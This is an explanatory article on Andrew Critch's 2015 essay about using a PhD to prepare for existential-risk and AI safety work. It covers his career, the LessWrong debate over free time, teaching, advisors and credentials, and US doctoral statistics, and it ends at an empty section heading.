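# Andrew Critch's "Deliberate Grad School": using a PhD to prepare for existential risk work

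## The essay, its author and the view it answers

*Deliberate Grad School* is a short 2015 essay by the mathematician Andrew Critch on how people who want to do good with their careers can use a PhD. He wrote mainly for people who hoped to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many people in those circles thought a PhD would only delay them. Critch replies that a self-driven student can make a PhD highly productive, "perhaps more so than many alternatives", and gives eight pieces of advice for doing so.

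Critch published the essay on his personal site and on LessWrong, where he posted it on 4 October 2015 under the username Academian. LessWrong is the main website of the rationality community, a loose network of people who study how to reason and decide better. The post has 38 points and 155 comments there, though a long stretch of the comments is about the philosophy of mathematics rather than doctoral study. The copy on Critch's site is undated, but it was up by 6 October, when Julia Galef recommended it in *Updates Archive*, the blog of CFAR, an organization she and Critch helped to run. One LessWrong commenter described the post as a cross-post from Critch's site, so the essay may have appeared there first. The two versions differ by only a word or two.

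### Critch in 2015

Critch finished his PhD in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2013, under Bernd Sturmfels. He had earlier begun a doctorate at the University of Toronto, but left with a master's degree in 2008 after finding that he preferred a different branch of geometry. At Berkeley, he moved in 2011 from pure algebraic geometry to its uses in statistics because he had become interested in machine learning. Critch's *Resume* (2017) lists a bachelor's degree completed in 20 months and roughly fifth place in Canada in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. He was an unusually quick student, which is relevant when he writes about exams that a student can pass "without too much studying".

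During his PhD, Critch cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on making better decisions. From the start, CFAR also aimed for some of the people it trained to go on to work on the world's most important problems. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates its incorporation as the Feynman Foundation to July 2011 and the announcement of its present name to May 2012. Both dates fall within Critch's years at Berkeley, which supports his statement that he helped found it as a student.

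After graduating, Critch put off a three-year research position at the Mathematical Biosciences Institute in Ohio to work full time on CFAR's curriculum for about a year. From April 2014 to August 2015 he was an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. In September 2015 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does theoretical research in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He posted the essay about a month later.

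Critch gives a shorter account in the essay. He got his top choice of postdoc (a temporary research job after the PhD, usually a step towards a professorship), decided not to take it, tried "earning to give", and ended up at MIRI. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. This account leaves out his full-time year at CFAR, so his turn away from academia looks more abrupt than it was.

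Critch writes on his site that he has since become a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to help research groups with their operations, and cofounded the company Encultured AI, where he is chief executive.

### "Grad school is a waste of time"

The essay opens with a view Critch often heard from friends interested in rationality, existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. They told him that "grad school is a waste of time" for someone who wants to have a real impact, and that such a person would do better to learn whatever is needed through deliberate practice, "instead of working within the confines of an institution". Deliberate practice is training focused on specific weaknesses, with feedback. For example, a pianist might drill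 the four bars that keep going wrong instead of playing the whole piece through every evening.

Critch's friends thus treated deliberate learning and graduate school as alternatives, whereas his title combines them. He does not object to people choosing what to learn and working at it on purpose, but he denies that they have to stay out of a university to do so.

Critch uses "deliberate" in a slightly different sense from the one in "deliberate practice". He mostly means that students should arrive at grad school with their own aims, "rather than passively expecting it to make you into anything in particular". Only his advice about teaching comes close to deliberate practice in the strict sense. The student picks a weak skill, holding the attention of people who would rather be elsewhere, and works on it by teaching such people. Most of the other advice is about free time, surroundings and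 the choice of topic. A friend could therefore accept that a PhD leaves room for one's own aims and still believe that focused training is faster outside a PhD.

Readers on LessWrong recognised the attitude in the comments under *Deliberate Grad School*. One said they had missed how much value there is in academia, and took this as a bad sign because anyone looking for the rationality community's blind spots should have found it. Ilya Shpitser, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied that he had been raising the issue "for ages". He thought the site's readers had picked up their "anti-academic sentiment" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong.

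Shpitser's example was an earlier LessWrong post, "Philosophy: a diseased discipline", by Luke Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI. Shpitser thought Muehlhauser lacked the background to make that judgment, and that such judgments gave outsiders a reason not to take LessWrong seriously. Another commenter asked for an argument about philosophy itself, preferably three. Shpitser said he wasn't very interested in convincing anyone, but pointed to the philosophers who work on causal inference and to a decision theory conference in Cambridge that philosophers hosted and MIRI attended.

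Muehlhauser had defenders. One found the post "a breath of fresh air" after reading philosophers who reject naturalism, roughly the view that the world science studies is the only one there is. A professional philosopher agreed that much of mainstream metaphysics and epistemology still relies on unhelpful methods, but thought Muehlhauser's rhetoric went too far. The philosopher also agreed with Shpitser that the hostility to academia was silly. This is better evidence for Critch's premise than Shpitser's complaint alone, because it comes from someone who thought Muehlhauser had a point.

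In a shorter exchange in the thread, two commenters discussed more directly whether to study at a university or alone. One wrote that textbooks and the internet can teach most of what a university teaches, for much less money. The other replied that professors know how the material fits together but never write this down for people studying alone. The first commenter, who was self-taught, had not found this true and said that a course catalog, a good textbook and a search engine had been enough. Neither offered evidence beyond personal experience. They may also have had different things in mind, since a textbook is a much better guide to an established subject than to doing research at its edge.

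The comment thread shows that people on the site knew the attitude and argued about it, but not how common it was. The attitude has lasted. Years later, Critch asked LessWrong's moderators whether the community had "systematically discounted the opinions and/or agency" of people outside it. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a later post by someone in a German doctoral program in AI safety, warns that most academic papers have no effect on the world.

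### How a US PhD works

Critch writes with American programs in mind. Doctoral students in the United States usually take courses for a year or more and then must pass qualifying exams, or "quals", before going on to the dissertation. The courses and exams are closely linked. The American Mathematical Society's *Grad School, Blogged* (2015) recommends a mathematics student's blog on topics that come up in first-year graduate courses and later in the quals.

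Qualifying exams vary a great deal. A former computer science student at the University of California, Los Angeles, recalled in the LessWrong thread that the exams there once consisted of two five-hour tests on consecutive days, covering everything from databases to theory. The department eventually dropped that format because it did nothing to prepare students for research and forced out good people.

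The dissertation is a long piece of original research that the student writes and then defends before a committee. An advisor, who is a professor, supervises the work, helps choose the problem and meets with the student regularly. Some students who don't complete the dissertation leave with a master's degree.

Most students at good programs pay no tuition. One commenter said they also received a stipend, usually about $25,000 a year in 2015. In return, students work part-time, either running classes and grading as teaching assistants or working in a professor's group as research assistants. Few students win fellowships, which pay them without requiring this work. The same commenter added that "the real cost is the ~5 years of your life". Economists call this an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up.

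According to his resume, Critch taught at Berkeley for 10 hours a week during his first year and a half, and for 20 hours a week in most of the later semesters. From January to July 2012 he spent 20 hours a week on research under Sturmfels instead, funded by a grant from DARPA, the research agency of the US military. He dates his cofounding of CFAR to that same spring. The free time he describes was therefore what remained after a half-time job, and when he helped start CFAR, that job was research in his own field.

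### The eight pieces of advice

Critch gives the advice in this order:

1. Find a flexible program, one that leaves a lot of free time once the exams are over; he names mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science.
2. Choose high-impact topics to learn about, even if the thesis has to be on something else.
3. Teach undergraduates, to learn how to win over a crowd that isn't particularly interested in you.
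4. Use the freedom to accomplish things outside the degree, as he did with CFAR.
5. Organize a graduate seminar, as practice for running research conferences.
6. Get exposure to experts, including those who speak at other departments' research talks.
7. Learn how productive researchers get their work done, and keep the methods that suit you.
8. Remember that you don't have to stay in academia, so that the hunt for a good postdoc doesn't dictate your research.

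This list contains two different answers to his friends. One is that a PhD in the right field gets in the way less than they suppose. A student with free afternoons can study a neglected topic or start an organization while a stipend covers the rent. The university is then a kind of patron, so the argument would apply equally well to any undemanding job with similar pay and hours.

The other answer is that a university has things a person studying alone will struggle to find, such as a room of bored calculus students, fellow students who will attend a seminar, and an advisor whose working habits they can watch up close. Critch learned from Sturmfels that he wrote papers much faster by trading rough drafts with a coauthor than by agonizing over each revision first. One LessWrong reader asked, half joking, whether a person could get all this by lurking around campus. Another doubted it, because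 so much useful knowledge is tacit and absorbed mainly by taking part in research.

Nearly all of Critch's examples come from his own life. The main exception is a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico that several graduate students helped organize. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose creators included CFAR alumni, ran the conference. These examples show that students can use a PhD to prepare for existential risk work, but not how often those who try succeed.

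### What Critch concludes

Critch addresses people who at some point seriously considered a PhD and felt that "do something more useful" was a compelling reason not to go. His conclusion is only that, before deciding, they should consider the most useful version of grad school they "could reliably make" for themselves and compare it with whatever else they would do with those years.

Critch bases his case for grad school on the skills and connections a student can gain along the way, not on the value of the degree as a credential. He writes that grad school "still isn't for everyone, and far from it", and he agrees with his friends that it "will not make you do good for the world".

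Critch corrects a lopsided comparison. Someone who compares an average PhD, with its required courses and a thesis that few people will read, with an energetic plan for self-study will nearly always choose self-study. But a person who could carry out that plan could probably also get more than the average out of a PhD. Critch doesn't mention that the same correction applies in reverse, since a student driven enough to use a PhD deliberately could also use a job or a year of independent study deliberately. Applied fairly, his test compares the best reliable version of each option, and it can favor a PhD or an alternative.

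Much then depends on the word "reliably". One commenter warned that the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take, "is going to eat you alive" under this method. Critch's wording partly answers the objection, since a student could not reliably make a PhD that works only if everything goes well. But he gives no way to tell in advance whether a planned PhD is reliable or needs everything to go well. For most applicants, the largest unknown is free time, which the rest of the plan depends on. One commenter had never seen anyone have it in a rigorous program.

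## Free time and the choice of what to work on

Critch never sets out his case for free time as a formal argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Some PhD programs leave students a great deal of free time.
2. The student can pass the qualifying exams without much studying.
3. The student will spend the time well without supervision.
4. An ordinary job or a startup would leave less time.

Critch's advice about topics also depends on students having free time. He wants them to learn about important subjects, and his favorite examples are AI safety and existential risk. If a student can't write a thesis on such a subject, he suggests choosing a related but more popular thesis topic, which can bring useful contacts, and studying the important subject in their free time.

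### Courses and exams

One commenter, eli_sennesh, had never seen ample free time in a rigorous program and thought Critch's post described only "a narrow slice of lucky individuals". But the commenter had not gone beyond master's level and was mostly passing on what academic acquaintances said.

A computer science student at Stanford disagreed. The exams there were easy and took at most two weeks of study, and everything else was research and a few classes. The student admitted that Stanford requires unusually few classes, and also asked whether "free time" includes thesis work that has a deadline. Critch doesn't say, which matters to his claim because someone who spends 60 hours a week on research of their own choosing has a lot of freedom but hardly any free time. They could write a thesis on AI safety but wouldn't have time to start an organization.

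By contrast, comments about the University at Buffalo describe a computer science PhD that left little free time. Students sat seven exams, five lasting half a day and two lasting 24 hours. For the first two years they took four classes a semester and helped to teach at least one, while preparing for the exams. Few began research before their third year, and the average PhD took eight years.

Eight years is close to the median time to a computer science doctorate, counting from the start of any graduate study. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government body, surveys people as they complete research doctorates. Its *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives that median as 8.2 years in 1999 and 7.4 in 2014. Counting only from the start of the doctoral program, the median was 5.7 years in 2014.

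eli_sennesh suspected that exams differ so much because prestigious departments can give easy ones, while poorer departments use them to get rid of students they can't support. The Buffalo account fits this, since only two professors in the department had grants. A student from a top-five physics program reported that everyone passed and that about half took the exam in their first year, but added that the students "weren't randomly selected". These are a few people's recollections, but they show Stanford and Buffalo differing enormously within one subject. Critch's advice to pick a flexible field is therefore too coarse, because an applicant also has to ask about the department.

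Easy exams don't remove the coursework either. Kun (2016), who did a mathematics PhD at the University of Illinois at Chicago, said his first year was the most work. He took five courses a semester, and graduate algebra was more work than all the others combined. Even in a field Critch recommends, the free time he describes may not begin until the second or third year.

### Who pays for the time

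After the exams, a student's freedom depends largely on their funding. Teaching takes up part of the week but doesn't restrict the research topic. A physicist in the thread says that working as a research assistant is basically thesis research, so it need not add hours, but the professor's grant then limits the choice of topic. The Stanford student had a fellowship and could work on anything. The only risk was trouble finding an academic job if the results were uninteresting.

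Teaching loads vary as well. One statistics student's department expected teaching in every year but the first and last. The student had avoided about half of it, partly because industry internships paid better and gave research experience. Acquaintances in computer science taught for only one or two semesters in total. The physicist thought that teaching can take a lot of time, but that nobody cares if a teaching assistant does it poorly. Another commenter replied that undergraduates are people and might care.

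NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* gives the main source of money for people who finished in 2024:

| Field | Teaching assistantship | Research assistantship or traineeship | Fellowship, scholarship or grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 63% | 16% | 15% |
| Computer science | 16% | 58% | 15% |
| Biology and biomedicine | 13% | 40% | 35% |
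| Physical sciences | 24% | 55% | 16% |
| Humanities | 40% | 2% | 37% |

Mathematics suits Critch's plan well. Nearly two-thirds of its graduates supported themselves mainly by teaching, which takes time but doesn't commit a student to a professor's topic. Most computer science graduates depended on research posts. However, Critch recommends only theoretical computer science, where funding may be more like that in mathematics than the figures for the whole field suggest.

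The biology row fits less well with Critch's contrast between mathematics and laboratory science. Fellowships and similar awards were the main support for more than twice as large a share of biologists as mathematicians, so funding alone would suggest that many biologists are quite free. But a fellowship doesn't speed up experiments, and a commenter on Critch's post stressed that students in the biological sciences do have to work with their mentor.

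### Mathematics and biology compared

Critch prefers mathematics because, he says, laboratory work takes time that cleverness can't always shorten. If he is right, biologists might take longer to graduate, and they do, slightly. According to NCSES's *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*, the 2024 median from entering the doctoral program was 5.3 years in mathematics and statistics, 5.8 in biology, and 5.7 in the physical sciences, which include chemistry, Critch's other example.

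Even this small gap is partly due to the share of students on temporary visas. These students finish sooner than others in both fields, and they earned about half of the doctorates in mathematics but only a quarter of those in biology. Among US citizens and permanent residents, the medians were 5.7 years in mathematics and 5.8 in biology. Engineers also took 5.3 years, although most of them relied on research assistantships.

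Philosophy, also on Critch's list, belongs to the humanities, where the median doctorate took 6.8 years, according to NCSES's *Median years to non-science and engineering research doctorate*. There is no sign that completion times have changed much since he wrote, as the mathematics median was also 5.3 years in 2014.

None of this refutes Critch, because years to graduation are a poor measure of weekly free time. A student who starts a nonprofit on the side may well graduate later than one who doesn't. But the medians do limit how much free time there can be. A mathematician who finishes in 5.3 years, after spending two on courses and exams, has a little over three years left and must also write the thesis in that time.

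The medians also leave out everyone who quit. *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (2017), by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, reports the share of US students who had finished within ten years as 41% in computer science, 52% in economics and 63% in the life sciences. Those students must have started by about 2007, and there is no figure for mathematics. The life sciences, where students work in laboratories, had a higher completion rate than computer science, the broad field that contains one of Critch's flexible subjects. The computer science programs were not necessarily harder, since some students probably left because they had good job offers.

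### Spending the time well

Critch restricts his advice to "self-driven" people, which makes the third premise true almost by definition. Applicants may find it much harder to tell whether they are self-driven in the right way. Good grades in courses with weekly deadlines are weak evidence of what someone will do in a month without any. 80,000 Hours notes that the lack of structure in a PhD leads many students to procrastinate, and that they often work alone with too little feedback to know how they are doing.

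One LessWrong reader asked whether a student who had passed the exams and had an easy teaching job could read interesting books indefinitely until something publishable came along. The physicist called this a red flag. In the physicist's experience, scientific research is about 1% big idea and 99% slow work to find out whether the idea is any good. A student with a neglectful advisor can do anything for about seven years, until people notice the lack of progress and send the student away with a master's degree.

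Working hard on one's own project isn't always enough either. The Buffalo commenter eventually threw out all of their independent research because no professor was interested enough to supervise it. Free time is therefore safer to spend on things that don't need a professor's approval, such as learning a subject or running an organization, than on a thesis no professor supports.

### The founding of CFAR

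Critch used his free time in graduate school to help found CFAR. He credits his program's flexibility for this, and says he could never have volunteered "for weeks at a time" while working a typical 9-to-5 job or at a startup. He judges the result partly by what CFAR's alumni did after its workshops, such as securing a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for AI safety research.

If CFAR was worth founding, Critch's experience is a good counterexample to the claim that grad school is always a waste of time. But it is a poor guide to an applicant's chances, because people whose side projects failed have less reason to write advice essays. Estimating those chances would require knowing about all the students who tried.

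It is also hard to say how much of the result was due to the PhD. Critch had cofounders, and the Musk donation was the work of people who had attended workshops, so it was only indirectly connected to his free time. CFAR might have started without him, or he might have found another way to take part.

His comparison with a job is more convincing, at least for the early days of an organization. A new nonprofit often can't pay anyone, so a founder needs an income that leaves part of the week free, and few employers let staff disappear for weeks. A doctoral stipend with a half-time teaching post can provide both the income and the time. This advantage shrinks once the nonprofit can pay salaries. Critch graduated before working at CFAR full time, but other people leave sooner. 80,000 Hours lists an interview with Katja Grace about leaving a PhD to found a nonprofit. Her field was philosophy,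 which Critch considers flexible.

### Postdocs and neglected topics

Free time doesn't help much if a student feels obliged to spend it improving their chances of getting an academic job. Critch's last piece of advice is therefore that students should remember they can leave academia.

Critch argues that a topic is more valuable to work on if it is important and neglected, meaning that few people work on it relative to its importance, because an extra researcher then adds more. But a neglected topic may also be unfashionable, and unfashionable research may not lead to a good postdoc, so a student who wants one has a reason to choose something more popular and less valuable. Students can drift this way without being told to, because professors run grad school. Becoming a professor is therefore the most visible career, and students start to judge their own work by its standards.

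The argument is plausible, but some topics are unfashionable because researchers have overlooked them, and others because researchers tried them and got nowhere. Hiring committees may be wrong only about the overlooked ones. A student who ignores fashion needs some other way to tell the two kinds apart, and Critch doesn't offer one here.

Critch's own example is the postdoc he won and then turned down. In retrospect, he thinks he "might have done more valuable work" during his PhD if he had decided beforehand against a typical postdoc. If he shaped his research to suit the academic market, he did so to keep open an option he never used. His regret is cautious, and he doesn't say which work he would have done instead. Keeping the option open may still have been reasonable at the time, as it is for any student who doesn't know whether to stay in academia. The advice is therefore strongest for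 people who already expect to leave.

His point is strengthened by the fact that most students who shape their research to get a professorship will never get one. 80,000 Hours cites a finding that in 2010 fewer than 15% of new PhDs in science, engineering and health found tenure-track posts, the usual route to a permanent professorship, within three years.

Leaving academia has also become more common. According to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, among graduates who had accepted a US job other than a postdoc, the share taking academic jobs fell between 2004 and 2024 from 73% to 39% in mathematics and statistics, and from 53% to 28% in computer science. The fall was uneven, with the mathematics share rising 12 percentage points in the final year. These figures also exclude the postdocs Critch worries about. In biology, more than half of new PhDs with definite plans in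 the US still go on to a postdoc, so the pressure he describes is probably stronger there.

### Is AI safety still unfashionable?

In 2015 Critch described AI safety as research that "isn't yet mainstream". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how much this had changed by 2025. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered work on existential risk from AI "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, says that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

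So we can no longer infer that AI safety as a whole is unfashionable from the fact that it is important. This also changes the earlier advice, because a computer science student who can write a thesis on AI safety has less need to study it in the evenings while writing about something else, and less need for a flexible program.

The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from interviews, and interest from many students doesn't guarantee many postdocs or professorships. Funding is also a constraint. Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in funding research on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most doctoral students in the field depend on research assistantships, so a professor without a grant for the topic may not be able to pay a student to work on it. Private donors fill some of the gap. Coefficient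 Giving, a large funder with ties to effective altruism and Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. In 2015, one of Critch's readers suggested that applicants contact professors who had won safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, and it is still sensible to look for an advisor with suitable funding.

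Companies now draw some researchers away from universities altogether. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. The average computer science stipend is also about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Even a student who does fashionable research and could easily find a job may therefore conclude that a PhD is the wrong place for that research.

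Fashion also influences what people work on within AI safety. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its outputs, has attracted so many students that some academics have taken it up to meet the demand for advisors. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about its appeal in 2024, saying that students need advisors, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided". Whether or not he is right, a student can now follow the crowd within AI safety, so Critch's warning also applies to choosing a problem in the field.

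## Skills, contacts and credibility

Critch's case rests partly on free time and partly on what students can learn and whom they can meet at a university. Four of his pieces of advice are about learning and meeting people.

### Teaching

Critch recommends teaching undergraduate tutorials because they offer practice with a "non-captive audience". A calculus class is less forgiving than the friends people often practise speaking to, who "already like you" and will sit politely through a muddled explanation. Critch found his teaching experience useful when he presented AI safety research, because he had to lead people step by step through arguments they had never heard.

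Students who have to pass the course are still "non-captive" in the sense that they can usually skip the tutorial. One commenter under the post said that sections without attendance grades are nearly empty. Another replied, "Not in my class." A third had hardly ever gone to a teaching assistant's office hours in college, except in one course where the professor couldn't explain anything and most of the class came. Teachers can therefore learn something from attendance about how well they are doing, though it also depends on how badly the professor lectures.

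Exams and homework give teachers better feedback. A commenter who had found teaching much more valuable than expected pointed out that a teacher has something definite to communicate and can later measure how well it got across. The commenter also had no time to worry about being nervous while teaching.

Teaching is only partial training for talks on AI safety. An AI researcher in 2015 might well have rejected the premises of an argument about existential risk, and tutorials don't prepare a speaker for that, because calculus students don't think calculus is false, even if they are bored. Teaching assistants also spend many hours grading, which one statistics student found especially slow and which doesn't improve their ability to hold a room's attention.

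Someone who wants only this skill could teach evening classes or run workshops instead. A PhD is more convenient because the university supplies a new class every term and pays the student to teach it.

### Seminars and the Puerto Rico conference

Critch wants students to practise organizing graduate seminars because he considers conferences critical for spreading important new research. A graduate seminar is a series of talks, usually by and for the students in a field. The organizer has to choose a theme, persuade people to speak and keep an audience coming.

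Critch's main example is the Puerto Rico conference, held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, which he says several graduate students helped organize. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists seven local organizers, and the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of six of them. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Meia Chita-Tegmark was doing research at Boston University, and an old copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* describes her as a graduate student there. János Kramár already had his master's degree and had worked in algorithmic trading. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were established physicists, and Richard Mallah led AI research at a software company.

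So the list includes one graduate student for certain and probably a second, fewer than "several" suggests, although students who weren't on the list may have helped. There was also a scientific organizing committee of eleven professors and industry leaders, including three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig.

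About 80 people came. Conn (2015) writes in *2015*, the institute's own review of the year, that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, but that essentially everyone had signed an open letter by the end. The letter called for research to make AI more robust and beneficial and endorsed a detailed list of research priorities. Thousands of people signed it later. Signing takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that the signers changed their own research.

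The money is better evidence. According to Conn, Elon Musk announced at the end of the conference that he would give the institute $10 million for research grants. The public announcement followed on 15 January. The institute received nearly 300 applications, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, with money from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving.

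It is much less clear that graduate students' organizing skills brought in the donation. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes Musk's explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He agreed with them, so he committed the money. If we take him at his word, the signers' eminence mattered most, and the senior committee probably did more than the students to attract them. Musk was also already receptive. He spoke at the conference, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) describes him as an advisor.

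The conference is good evidence that a single research event can have large effects, and Krakovna's part in it shows that a doctoral student can help run one. She had also cofounded the institute. Neither her biography nor Chita-Tegmark's mentions organizing a seminar. The biographies are only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence, but Critch's claim that seminars are good practice still lacks direct support.

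Kramár comes closest to the path Critch describes. He organized two MIRIx workshops (small local events connected with MIRI's research) in Boston in 2014, then joined the Future of Life Institute as a researcher and event organizer. He practised on small events before a large one, but only after a master's degree and a year in trading. His example supports the value of the practice and shows that people can get it outside a PhD.

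### Meeting experts

Critch also advises students to go to colloquia, the research talks that departments hold, often with outside speakers. As a mathematics student, he regularly attended cognitive science and neuroscience colloquia and picked up perspectives that were useful to him at CFAR. A textbook can teach the settled part of a subject, but at a colloquium students can hear what researchers are currently arguing about and learn from the questions afterwards which claims other experts doubt.

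Critch has in mind "a top 10 US school" with world experts on many topics, so the advice is less useful at a small department. Of his four pieces of advice, it is also the easiest to follow without enrolling, because many departments let anyone attend their talks and many talks are now online.

To make an expert a contact, a student usually needs to work with them or be introduced, not just listen to them. The biographies from the Future of Life Institute show doctoral students who had gained access to the right people. Besides Krakovna, they include Paul Christiano of Berkeley, Owain Evans of MIT, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, and Nicholas Hay, whose advisor was Stuart Russell. Russell was on the scientific committee, so Hay's case suggests that a PhD can produce contacts through an advisor.

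But the biographies also include Nate Soares, a research fellow at MIRI who had bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics and had worked at Google. They also list Benja Fallenstein, who had a bachelor's degree from Vienna and did mathematical research on AI safety. A person could therefore reach the same people by doing research for a specialist organization.

### Working habits and the advisor

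Critch learned from Sturmfels to trade rough drafts with a coauthor. This probably saves time because the coauthor can object to a section before anyone has spent a week polishing it. A reader of the finished paper wouldn't see this process, since the discarded drafts aren't in it.

Critch says only that the method works "for me", and he wants students to watch a variety of researchers rather than copy one. A job as a research assistant or on a company's research team can offer the same chance if someone productive is willing to write with a beginner.

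One commenter thought that this missed the most important part of a PhD, which is having an advisor who serves as "a powerful and wise mentor". The commenter wrote that students who don't attach themselves to such a mentor are "doing it wrong", and that rationalists greatly underrate mentorship. In the commenter's view, most people at about 22 don't know what they are doing and need direction. The skills behind great research are also partly implicit, and even the advisor may not know which of their own habits are the good ones, so the student has to learn by spending a lot of time around the advisor.

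The commenter knew a professor who had studied under a Nobel laureate and who took his own students out for coffee almost every day to discuss work. His students generally did much better research than average. These conversations may have helped, but such a professor can also choose among unusually good applicants.

Another commenter mostly agreed but saw a risk in depending on one advisor, because advisors sometimes die or move away with little notice and universities can be very bad at finding replacements. An advisor's Nobel Prize also doesn't help the student much if the advisor is unpleasant and always away giving speeches.

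The commenter who had studied at Buffalo doubted that students got much mentorship. Advisors had little to say until a student had a dissertation topic. After that, the commenter had seen only two kinds of advisor. Some had students write code and do the tedious work on the advisor's projects, and kept them from graduating for as long as possible. Others encouraged the students and put their own names on the students' papers.

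In reply, the mentor enthusiast described "a friend", plainly the commenter, who had an exploitative advisor and took over six years to graduate. The friend suffered but learned a great deal from the work and was glad to have done the PhD. The commenter also described an actual friend, who was sure that *Science* would reject his paper. His encouraging advisor told him to submit it anyway, and the journal accepted it. A student can't easily learn that sort of judgment from a book, and the commenter had seen no comparable mentoring since leaving academia.

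These stories show how much advisors vary, which is a reason for applicants to talk to a professor's current and former students before accepting a place. It is also a reason to follow Critch's advice and learn from several people. Adam Gleave, who did a PhD in machine learning at Berkeley, makes this case in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. He has seen plenty of people whose advisor lacked important qualities, and most of them became fine researchers. He admits this may be partly because programs select promising people, but adds that students can also learn from classes, labmates, senior postdocs and peer reviewers, and that part of their job is to decide whom to listen to and when.

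### The degree as a credential

None of these benefits depends on finishing the PhD. A student who teaches for three years, runs a seminar, writes papers with a good advisor and then leaves with a master's degree keeps the skills and contacts, and Critch's case relies only on these.

Unlike skills and contacts, a credential comes only when a student completes the thesis. It reassures people who have never met the holder and can't judge the holder's work. Later writers have disagreed about how much it matters for people who want to reduce existential risk.

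In 2017, 80,000 Hours argued in favor of getting a PhD, using pandemic control as its example. The best options in that field seemed to be research or policy work in places such as think tanks and government agencies. It said that some of the best roles were open only to people with PhDs, and that in the others a relevant PhD would probably lead to faster promotion. 80,000 Hours also worried that untrained people could do harm by launching ill-considered projects, but this is a reason to acquire skill, which someone could do without earning the diploma.

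*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes the case for the credential in AI safety too. According to the post, "the world is credentialist", and so are many institutions that matter for AI safety, especially larger ones that need an academic signal to assess technical ability.

The former doctoral student in Germany who warned about papers without effect disagrees. The student thinks people in machine learning and AI safety care very little about degrees and a great deal about whether someone can show good work. The leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, for example, have no graduate degrees. So a PhD isn't strictly required even for senior research posts, but two exceptional careers are weak evidence of how an ordinary applicant without one will fare. The former student accepts that professors need a PhD, and that one adds credibility in AI governance and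 can help people rise in some organizations.

How much a PhD helps an applicant's credibility depends largely on whether the people hiring can judge the work themselves. An interpretability team can read an applicant's code and papers. A government office that wants advice on AI may have nobody who can, and will then give more weight to the degree.

Even where employers look only at a candidate's work, a PhD can help by giving students several years of pay and supervision in which to produce some. A lab that ignores degrees could therefore still hire many people who have them, and it may also hire people who left partway. *AI safety researcher career review* gives the example of Catherine Olsson, who began a PhD at New York University on computational models of human vision and then moved to OpenAI. The review also recommends engineering as an alternative for people who don't want to be research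 scientists.

How useful a PhD is for building skills also depends on the role. Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the usual alternatives are much worse at training research leads, the people who decide what a research project should investigate. He also says that a PhD isn't the best preparation for most roles in AI safety. His argument is about training, so it would hold even if employers gave no weight to the degree itself.

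People who want a PhD mainly for the credential can check whether they need it by applying for jobs first. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* calls it a mistake to start a PhD before finding out whether one can go straight into the work. An offer shows that the applicant doesn't need the degree for that job. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the applicant may have lacked the degree, the skills, or someone at the organization who knew their work.

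## Later advice and the cost of the years

Only a few documents show anyone passing on Critch's advice. CFAR recommended the essay early on, calling it useful and quoting its tip about flexible programs, but praise from Critch's own organization is weak evidence of how outsiders received it.

An exchange on LessWrong from about 2019 is better evidence. A reader in Australia, with a job and children, was planning a PhD as a way into AI safety. A doctoral student about to start a fourth year advised choosing a thesis committee that is easy to get along with and open to long-term concerns. The student also suggested working on alignment in one's free time until the work is good enough to attract funding, or else learning what one needs within the PhD program. For the second option, the student recommended "Deliberate Grad School" and another essay by Critch, "Leveraging Academia". The student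 was probably Alex Turner, because the reader thanked them for "Swimming Upstream", Turner's 2018 post.

The advice didn't suit the reader well. A PhD would pay a quarter of the reader's salary, and the topic would be real-time scene interpretation, a branch of computer vision. The reader expected more freedom to choose a topic outside a PhD.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours also encouraged its readers to apply for PhDs, and admitted that it had previously been more pessimistic about them. This similarity to Critch's advice is not evidence that he influenced it. Its reading list of about two dozen articles and interviews omits his essay, and it had become more optimistic because more of the careers it recommended favored a PhD and more donors were willing to fund graduates.

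### Critch's advice in 2018

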